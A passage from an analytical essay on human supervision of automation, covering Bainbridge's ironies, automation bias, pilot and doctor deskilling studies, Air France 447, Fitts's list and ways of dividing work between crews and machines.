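Other research suggests that airspeed failures are hard even for good pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airline pilots in a small study took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. The NASA paper *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* concludes that highly skilled pilots can still become confused, despite years of industry attention to the problem. Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the Brittleness Problem* that crews have become less able to adapt while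 aircraft have grown more complex. If so, an average crew today may be less capable than the rescues of the 1980s suggest.

### Can only people handle the unforeseen?

Sarter and colleagues expect airliners to need pilots for the foreseeable future, mainly because of hidden faults and failures that nobody anticipated. Much of their case against machines comes from a 2021 article by Rob Toews, who wrote that AI lacks common sense, stops learning after training, does not understand cause and effect, and cannot reason ethically. Sarter and colleagues infer that a machine cannot cope with unforeseen events.

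This is out of date as a general claim about AI. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Olympiad problems are designed so that no standard rule leads straight to the answer. Solving them takes what Rasmussen called knowledge-based reasoning, so machines can now do that in at least some fields.

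A crew has one aircraft and sometimes less than a minute to act, whereas a mathematician can discard failed attempts and check a proof before publishing it. When both engines of British Airways Flight 38 lost power less than a minute before landing at Heathrow in 2008, the captain had one chance to stretch the glide. He partly retracted the flaps, which carried the aircraft over a set of antennas, and everyone survived.

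Machines can also fail when a situation changes only slightly. Sarter and colleagues cite a 2019 article on how putting stickers on a stop sign or rotating a picture can make image-recognition systems misidentify objects that people would still recognise.

That evidence is too old to show how often a current system would fail, let alone one built for flying. But the inconsistency matters, because a system might handle an emergency correctly and then mishandle a slightly different version. The simulator experiment showed that pilots are inconsistent too. The visual errors also matter, because a crew may need to assess damage by sight. After an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, a pilot went into the cabin, looked at the wing and saw fuel leaking. The crew then decided not to transfer fuel between the wings.

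To show that a machine can replace pilots in unforeseen situations, researchers would have to test it and ordinary airline crews in the same emergencies, with the same information and time to act. The machine's developers must not have seen the emergencies in advance. The emergencies should include false sensor readings, several failures at once and damage that no checklist covers, each repeated with small variations. Researchers would also have to run many normal flights to find out how often the machine causes trouble when nothing is wrong.

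To be 95 per cent confident that the machine fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when n ≈ 3/p. Running 3,000 trials is feasible for software in a simulator, but testing human crews on the same scale would be very expensive.

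Even then, the trials could include only failures that their designers had thought of, and a simulator may not reproduce how a badly damaged aircraft behaves. Airlines could partly address this by running the software on ordinary flights without letting it control anything, and recording what it would have done whenever the crew stepped in. Investigators could then examine the cases where the crew and the software disagreed, and begin to estimate how many accidents pilots prevent that the software would not.

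## What happens to people who are left to supervise automation?

On most airline flights, the autopilot does most of the flying while the crew watches it, ready to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement gives people a job they are bad at and takes away the practice they need to get better at it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and these can become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator also keeps every task the designer could not work out how to automate, and these tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting.

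Taking over from a failed machine is the hardest task left to human supervisors. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot and overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may handle the plant like a beginner, unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Yet people usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, and that requires more skill than normal operation.

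Supervisors also need to know what the plant has just been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor responding to an alarm has to act before understanding what has been happening.

If designers install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also expected monitoring to get harder over time, because the first supervisors of automated plants had learned to run them by hand and their successors would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get so little practice at work.

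Bainbridge's paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments. Its claims about several weaknesses are plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Wandering attention and complacency

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The decline is worrying, but "impossible" is too strong, because they still caught about three quarters of the double steps in the second half-hour.

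Pilots' attention also drifts more when the machine does more of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and, roughly every two minutes, asked them what kind of thing they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time. That share fell to 12 per cent when they steered by hand with the flight director showing them what to do, and to 7 per cent when they flew by hand using only the basic instruments.

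The evidence on cars is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found workload similar to that of ordinary driving.

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested for this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout noticed about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four fifths for those whose system alternated between high and low reliability.

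When participants only had to monitor, they caught faults well even if the system's reliability was constant. So complacency may partly be a reasonable decision to spend limited attention on the tasks that seem to need it, though it is still dangerous if the machine fails. Designers can't solve this by making the machine fail more often because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators would then stop trusting it.

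Automation can also free attention for planning. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to steer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the mistakes that result from both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simple simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Half also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

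The aid sometimes failed to report an event that it should have reported. Students who had the aid responded to 59 per cent of these events, while those working without it responded to 97 per cent. At other times the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

Experience does not seem to remove the bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), the same researchers and Susan Heers tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. A message falsely reported an engine fire while the engine's other readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, and about two thirds later remembered a confirming sign that had never appeared. These false memories suggest that the pilots had not simply decided to play safe, though shutting down one engine of several may be sensible when ignoring a real fire could be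 much worse. The pilots had also said beforehand that a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire.

Doctors make similar mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and found that clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with design limitations, so it cannot show how large the effect is in practice.

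### What airline pilots forget

Casner and colleagues found that pilots had kept their skill at handling the aircraft better than one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with the autopilot, flight director and auto-throttle all switched off, but the group mostly stayed on course and at the right height when they had to fly that way.

The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next part of the route automatically. Only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven missed the point where they should have broken off the approach, by two miles or more. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could still work the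 old radio navigation equipment, but they went wrong because they failed to check where they were and what had to happen next.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. In the third, every airspeed reading in the cockpit became wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. When it first went off, fourteen lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

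Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have got out of the habit of following the flight when the computer navigates, and so lost the skill. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so the experiment shows that the skills were weak, not that they had declined. Easily distracted pilots may never have been good navigators. A real co-pilot would also point out mistakes, but the co-pilot in the experiment worked for the researchers and had instructions not to.

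A larger study reached a less favourable conclusion about handling skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand with basic instruments and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. The two results can both be right, because Casner and colleagues counted only height errors over 300 feet and speed errors over ten knots, so they would have missed a moderate loss of precision.

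Chialastri reports that the FAA has suggested "back to basics" training, in which pilots practise flying without automation. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this training should include working out the aircraft's position and diagnosing faulty instruments, as well as handling the controls.

### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

Medicine offers before-and-after measurements that the pilot study lacked. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the appointment, so the researchers could compare examinations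 done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

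There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres replaced the screening patients with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, the later examinations found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved unaided a few months before. Two of the centres had started with much higher detection rates than the others, and their rates also fell furthest, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

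A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across, instead of counting adenomas.

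| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced Norwegian doctors had returned to about their starting level, so using the AI had neither lastingly improved their skill nor harmed it. The result for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill.

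*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline over time, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it.

Together, the three studies make it doubtful that a few months of AI assistance greatly weakens experienced doctors' skills. None of them tests Bainbridge's more serious worry about people who have used the automation since their first day of training and never learned to work without it.

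### Surprise

Supervisors who are attentive and well practised can still misunderstand what the machine is doing. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something they did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation Surprise* (2017) and found that each had about three a year on average. Fewer than one in ten of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots had to recognise and remember these events to report them, so the true rate may be higher.

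The simulator study by Casner and colleagues contains a possible example of partial automation being worse than none. Pilots climbing away from an abandoned landing strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but left the auto-throttle and flight director on, and in only 2 of 32 when they switched those off as well. The researchers had seen a weaker version of this pattern earlier in the flight, and suspected that the cause was either the auto-throttle or the pilots' understanding of how it behaves without the autopilot.

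### Air France Flight 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report on the flight in 2012.

At 02:10 UTC, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting readings, so the autopilot and then the auto-throttle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the protection that normally prevents an Airbus pilot from stalling the aircraft.

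The less experienced of the two co-pilots took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, it began again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying kept the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

By then the tubes were working again. The captain's airspeed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds and the standby instrument for 54. If the pilots had held the nose angle and engine power roughly where they had been, the aircraft would probably have kept flying safely.

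The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and the stall warning had stopped. The aircraft's designers had programmed its computers to reject readings of the wing's angle to the air when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not work without those readings. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

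The BEA found that the crew made inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and failed to diagnose the stall. It also found that neither co-pilot had been trained in manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. No display clearly showed the crew that the computers had detected conflicting speeds. At times the flight director reappeared and displayed commands to raise the nose, which may have encouraged the pilot flying to do so. This model of pitot tube was known to ice up, and Air France had begun replacing it but had not yet reached this aircraft.

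The pilots reacted within seconds, although the crash is often blamed on inattention. It is better evidence of missing practice and of a machine that its supervisors could not interpret. As Bainbridge had warned, the automation handled everything except the situation its designers had not equipped it for, and people who had never practised that situation then had to take over.

It also shows how much crews can differ. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which similar Airbuses had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Some of those crews did not identify the problem either, but none lost control. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although they knew they were in a simulator. The design flaws and lack of training made a bad response more likely, but not inevitable.

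### Do the experiments predict what happens in real control rooms?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues looked for a general rule in their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better while the automation worked and worse after it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure.

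The penalty seemed far larger in experiments where the more advanced system chose what to do instead of just presenting information. The second correlation reached −0.90 there. This would help designers, but the result comes from only two experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that only one of those four measured how people coped after the automation failed. It found no effect. They also write that such models had been of little use in predicting results during 20 years of realistic simulator studies.

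Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. A computer system helped them work through test procedures at four settings, from fully manual to highly automated. Crews handled failures no worse with more automation, and by the researchers' measure they were more aware of the situation.

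Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve stuck open while the computer system went on working normally, and an aid that keeps working ought to help in an emergency. They also objected that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. The first objection is convincing. The experiment gives operators a reason to welcome automated help with a faulty plant, but it doesn't show how they would cope if the automation went wrong.

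The lumberjack effect is fairly well established for students doing simple tasks, but nobody has properly tested it on professionals in a complex control room. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, concludes that students can stand in for experts in identifying safety concerns related to workload. Students are much less suitable for studying loss of skill or complacency, because they have no old skill to lose and haven't spent years watching a machine that never failed. Laboratory experiments could therefore understate these problems as easily as exaggerate them.

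### Involve people more, or take them out?

If supervisors lose attention and practice when a machine does nearly everything, one response is to give them back some of the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator where that would be unsafe. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also wanted training to teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. She wrote that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence".

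Another remedy is to make the automation's actions easier to see. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not reproduce the benefit in a further experiment with automation that carried out whole procedures. The remedy may therefore be least effective in the most automated systems. Casner and colleagues question whether people can get better at monitoring a system that rarely fails.

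Anyone who wants to keep people involved therefore has to show that doing so works. A good trial would follow professionals through months of routine work, some with regular hands-on practice and some without, and then test both groups with the same unannounced failures. It would also have to count the mistakes people make while practising. If hand-flying causes more trouble on routine flights than it prevents when automation fails, airlines should restrict it to simulators.

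The other response is to remove the supervisor, and Bainbridge accepted this for some failures. She wrote that a process that can go wrong within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. Some medical systems already work without a specialist checking each result. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI, working alone, screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It correctly identified 87 per cent of those who had the disease and 91 per cent of those who did not, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

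Poor supervision partly strengthens the case for replacing people, because supervisors who catch few of a machine's failures prevent fewer accidents than their presence suggests. But that doesn't make the machine more reliable. The Air France autopilot disconnected because its designers had given it no safe way to continue without airspeed readings, and an aircraft without pilots would have needed such a way. An eye-screening system can refer a doubtful case to a doctor, and many plants can shut down, but an aircraft over the Atlantic has to keep flying.

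Advocates of removing the human supervisor therefore have to show that the machine can detect its own faults and reach a safe state without help, and that accidents fall overall, counting those that even a bored and unpractised supervisor now prevents. They also need to have actually removed the supervisor. Wisk still has supervisors on the ground, who could have all the problems Bainbridge described, with less information about each aircraft than a pilot on board would have.

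## How should work be divided between people and machines?

People who supervise automation often end up with whatever tasks its designers could not automate. Designers can instead deliberately divide tasks between people and machines, which engineers call function allocation. The best-known guide to function allocation appeared in a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts, who had studied cockpit errors a few years earlier, edited the report.

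### Fitts's list

The report contains 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. In shortened form they are:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
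| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means automating every function that machines perform better and leaving the rest to people. In air traffic control, a computer would predict whether two aircraft were going to come too close, and a controller would deal with a pilot who sounded confused on the radio.

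Fitts and his nine co-authors wrote about "present-day machines" and said that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. They urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. They also warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and they wanted people to have active work that kept them alert. Thirty-two years later, Bainbridge made much the same points in *Ironies of Automation*.

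These warnings conflict with the rule. If a machine flies better than a pilot, then under the rule the machine flies and the pilot monitors it. Neither column of the list includes monitoring a reliable machine for hours, and the list has no place for tasks that both people and machines do badly. In 1962, Fitts wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

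### Jordan's objection

Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that engineers should stop comparing people with machines. He thought the facts in the lists were "all correct" but that the comparison led to a conclusion its users did not intend. To compare a pilot with an autopilot, an engineer has to describe both in the same terms, such as reaction time and accuracy. An engineer who can describe a pilot's task that precisely can usually build a machine to do it, and can then keep improving the machine. Once a person is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". He preferred to see the two as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are the reverse.

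Using Fitts's list as a reason to keep people is a problem because machines can overtake people at the abilities it lists as human strengths, and in some cases they have. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively, and that computers could also beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces.

But Jordan's argument does not show that removing people would be a mistake. If a machine could do every part of a job better, that would be a good reason to use it. His contrast between people and machines also depends on machines having "no flexibility whatsoever", which was fair in 1963 but no longer is.

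### The substitution myth

Lists like Fitts's are nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that such lists cannot settle how to divide work, because automation changes the work that remains and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Critics call the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else the "substitution myth".

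A pilot who steers by hand while an auto-throttle manages the engines has to anticipate what the auto-throttle will do, because a change in engine power tends to move the nose up or down and the pilot must correct for it. This task does not exist when one person controls both, so the auto-throttle adds a job as well as removing one. The added job may help explain why the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues strayed from their assigned speed more often with the auto-throttle and flight director on than with both off.

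Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, compare the promised benefits of automation with its observed effects. Designers expect it to free people's attention, but it often gives them more to keep track of. Designers also expect operators to need less knowledge, but operators need new knowledge about the machine. Organisations tend to use up any spare capacity by demanding more or faster work. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* adds that someone has to check that the machine is working properly, and gives engineers a template for including this supervision in their system models.

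Dekker and Woods would rather ask, "How do we make them get along together?" That is a good question, but a designer still has to decide whether to install the auto-throttle. They show that automation has side effects, but not that these outweigh its benefits. To use the inequality aE > N + P, a designer needs estimates of both a, the share of human-error accidents that a machine would avoid, and N, the accidents it would add. Fitts's list helps with a, and accidents from poor coordination between people and machines belong in N.

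The two critics also go too far in saying that quantitative allocation "does not work" because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Casner and colleagues measured one of these effects by counting how often pilots strayed from their speed.

### The list as an approximation

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as an adequate approximation. They think it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine outperforms people at it and otherwise have little reason to. They conclude that the list meets all six criteria they use to judge it as a scientific theory, including plausibility, simplicity and fit with the data. Computers usually collect the data and handle routine control while people diagnose and plan, much as the list would predict. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity are hard to test and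 do not specify whether to automate a particular function.

The complaint is fair, but they defend the list only as an explanation of decisions that engineers have already made, and expressly not as a guide to new ones. A theory can correctly predict that engineers will automate whatever machines do better without showing that this improves safety. Engineers' decisions may also fit the list partly because engineers use it. A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that it was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

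Hollnagel and Dekker object that Fitts's kind of engineering tried to make people perform as reliably as machines, through training, design and automation. That may be true of the field that grew out of his work, but the foreword to the 1951 report warned against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

A better version of the comparison takes conditions into account. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) adds expertise to Rasmussen's levels of skill, rules and knowledge. People gain expertise by using their knowledge in very different conditions. She argues that a task suits automation when uncertainty is low and the machine's sensors are reliable. Autopilots do well because gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the aircraft's motion precisely. Surgeons in 2014 still guided surgical robots by remote control because the robots' sensors were not reliable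 enough for automatic control. On this view, a task that suits a machine may stop suiting it when conditions change, for example when a sensor ices up.

### Three meanings of "complementary"

People who call humans and machines complementary may mean any of three things:

- Division of labour: each does what it does best.
- Mutual checking: each looks for the other's mistakes.
- Joint action: they work on the task together, and each can predict and direct the other.

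These meanings require different designs. Division of labour needs only a boundary between tasks. Mutual checking needs some overlap, since nobody can check work without independent knowledge of it. Joint action needs communication in both directions during the work. An autopilot that flies perfectly but displays nothing is a good division of labour, but the pilot can neither check it nor work with it.

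Chialastri mainly supports division of labour. He assigns most skill- and rule-based work to automation and reserves knowledge-based decisions for the pilot. He also wants some checking of automated systems, because he worries that pilots who are out of the loop will fail to question them.

He only partly supports joint action. He quotes Parasuraman and Sheridan's point that automation changes human activity instead of just replacing it, and the view that people need transparency, predictability and enough influence over a system before they can be responsible for it. But he sets no matching requirement for the machine to anticipate the pilot. He describes the automation that replaced the flight engineer as a "silent crew-member", and advocates of joint action object to that silence.

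### KOMPASS

*The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* (Grote, Waefler and colleagues, 2002) describes KOMPASS, a Swiss method for designing automated workplaces. It belongs to a tradition that began with studies of British coal mines. New machinery had led the mines to replace small teams, whose members could do one another's jobs, with larger, more specialised shifts. Productivity suffered, and researchers from the Tavistock Institute blamed the lack of direct coordination when something disrupted the work. They concluded that designers should plan the jobs and the machinery together.

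KOMPASS rejects three common ways of allocating tasks: assigning each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine; automating everything possible and leaving people the rest; and comparing the abilities of people and machines, as Fitts's list does. None of them is meant to create a job that a person can do well. Comparing abilities can leave people with what Bainbridge called an impossible task, supervising a machine that was installed because it does the work better than they do.

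The method gives designers criteria at three levels. For the interaction between person and machine, they ask whether the operator can understand, predict and influence the process, who has the authority to decide, and how flexible the arrangement is. For the individual job, they ask whether it is a complete task with planning, variety and opportunities to learn. For the whole work system, they ask whether people can correct a disturbance at its source, before it spreads. The people who will do the work take part in the design.

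Waefler has since helped apply one of these criteria, process transparency, to AI that controls railways. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a large AI system into small autonomous parts that a traffic controller can understand. The controller would set the strategy and decide which parts to use.

To find suitable parts, designers break the controller's work into goals, tasks and subtasks. Starting with the smallest subtasks, they rate each as low, medium or high for clarity of purpose, transparency and size. If a subtask scores badly, they move up a level and try again. "Select the best rerouting strategy" fails because it involves several unstated trade-offs. Finding the trains that a blockage will affect within a given period is a better candidate, since a controller can see what information it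 needs and follow the rule.

This would give the controller real work to do, but understandable parts can still combine in ways that nobody understands, as happened in the Airbus that lost cabin pressure when its co-pilot deleted a radio beacon. Dettling and colleagues try to guard against this by giving lower scores to parts with hidden side effects, which works only if the designers can spot those effects.

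### Starting from the pilot's role

Schutte (2017), in *How to make the most of your human*, argues that assigning each cockpit task to whichever does it better, pilot or machine, makes poor use of pilots and may handicap them. He proposes that designers first ask why the aircraft needs a human at all. They should then give the pilot the functions that this role requires, and use automation to counter the specific human weaknesses that interfere with that role.

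The order of these steps matters in practice. A pilot whose job is to handle situations that no designer foresaw needs to know the aircraft's position, fuel and condition at all times. Such a pilot should perhaps do some of the navigation, even though a computer does it more accurately, because doing the work keeps the pilot informed. The computer could check for slips, such as a mistyped altitude.

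Under Schutte's method, pilots will make some mistakes on routine flights that a computer would not have made. The method is worthwhile only if the pilots' better understanding prevents more accidents than those mistakes cause. Schutte also starts by asking what the human is needed for, and if designers cannot answer, his method gives them no reason to keep one.

### Requirements for joint activity

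In 2004, Gary Klein, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published ten challenges for turning automation into a "team player". In a 2013 article that drew on this work, Bradshaw and colleagues write that any team player, human or machine, must be able to observe, understand and predict what the others are doing. A machine therefore has to show what it is doing, why, and when it will finish, and respond to human direction when something goes wrong. David Woods calls machines that lack these abilities "strong silent automation".

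The article also distinguishes between how much a machine can do without help and how much freedom people allow it, which people tend to conflate under the word "autonomy". People trust a machine too much when they allow it more freedom than it can handle, and waste its ability when they allow it less. NASA knowingly underused the abilities of its early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers directed closely because a failure would have cost so much.

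These requirements would hold even if the machine were at least as good as a person at everything, because even a brilliant colleague causes trouble by changing the plan without telling anyone. Better machines therefore weaken the case for division of labour more than the case for good communication. But the requirements apply only when a team includes a person, and they do not show that the team needs one.

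### One approach in fog

Suppose an airliner is approaching an airport on autopilot and auto-throttle in thickening fog. The crew must see the runway lights by 100 feet or climb away. At 1,500 feet, one of the two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, suddenly reads zero. An auto-throttle normally reduces power just before touchdown, so if it relies on this reading, it will reduce power far too early. A fault of this kind contributed to the crash of a Boeing 737 near Amsterdam in 2009.

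| | Division of labour | Mutual checking | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who senses? | The machine reads height and speed; the crew look for the lights | Both follow the height, using separate instruments | Both, and each passes on what the other needs |
| Who decides? | The machine sets the power; the crew decide whether to land | The same, but each can challenge the other | The crew set a plan; the machine suggests changes to it |
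| Who acts? | The machine, until the crew take over | The machine, but a warning from either side can end the approach | The machine, within the plan; the crew can redirect part of it |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | The machine compares its altimeters and monitors the crew; the crew monitor the machine | Both, against the shared plan |

When work is divided between people and machines, each can do its job properly and the aircraft can still crash. Suppose the auto-throttle responds as designed to a false height reading while the crew look for the lights. The speed falls, and the crew may not learn of the fault until the stall warning. Following Cummings's reasoning, the designer could hand the throttles to the crew whenever a sensor becomes unreliable, but somebody would first have to notice that the sensor was unreliable.

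Mutual checking deals with this directly, though it is less effective than it looks. The chance that a fault gets past both checks is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(crew miss, given that the machine has missed).

Suppose the machine's comparison of its altimeters misses one fault in 100, and a crew working without it would miss three in 100. If the checks were independent, only three faults in 10,000 would get past both. But people rely on monitors. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students without an aid missed 3 per cent of events, while those with one missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report. At that rate, 41 faults in 10,000 would get past both checks, nearly 14 times as many as with independent checks but far fewer than the 300 the crew would miss alone. More would get through if the crew's display took its height from the same faulty altimeter.

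With joint action, the machine displays the disagreement and warns that it is about to reduce power. The crew tell it to ignore the bad altimeter and keep following the landing beam. They have already entered their plan to climb away and divert if they see no lights at 100 feet, so the machine can prepare for the climb and hold back minor messages until it is over.

All this takes attention at one of the busiest points of the flight, and near the ground there is no time for it, as the hard landing at O'Hare showed. For the last few hundred feet, the designer has to decide in advance what will happen, such as an automatic climb. Chialastri describes autopilots that already do this when they detect a dangerous change in the wind. A cockpit can combine all three arrangements, with the machine keeping the aircraft on the beam, the crew and machine both checking the height, and the two working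 out together where to divert while there are still minutes to spare.

### Do these methods make systems safer?

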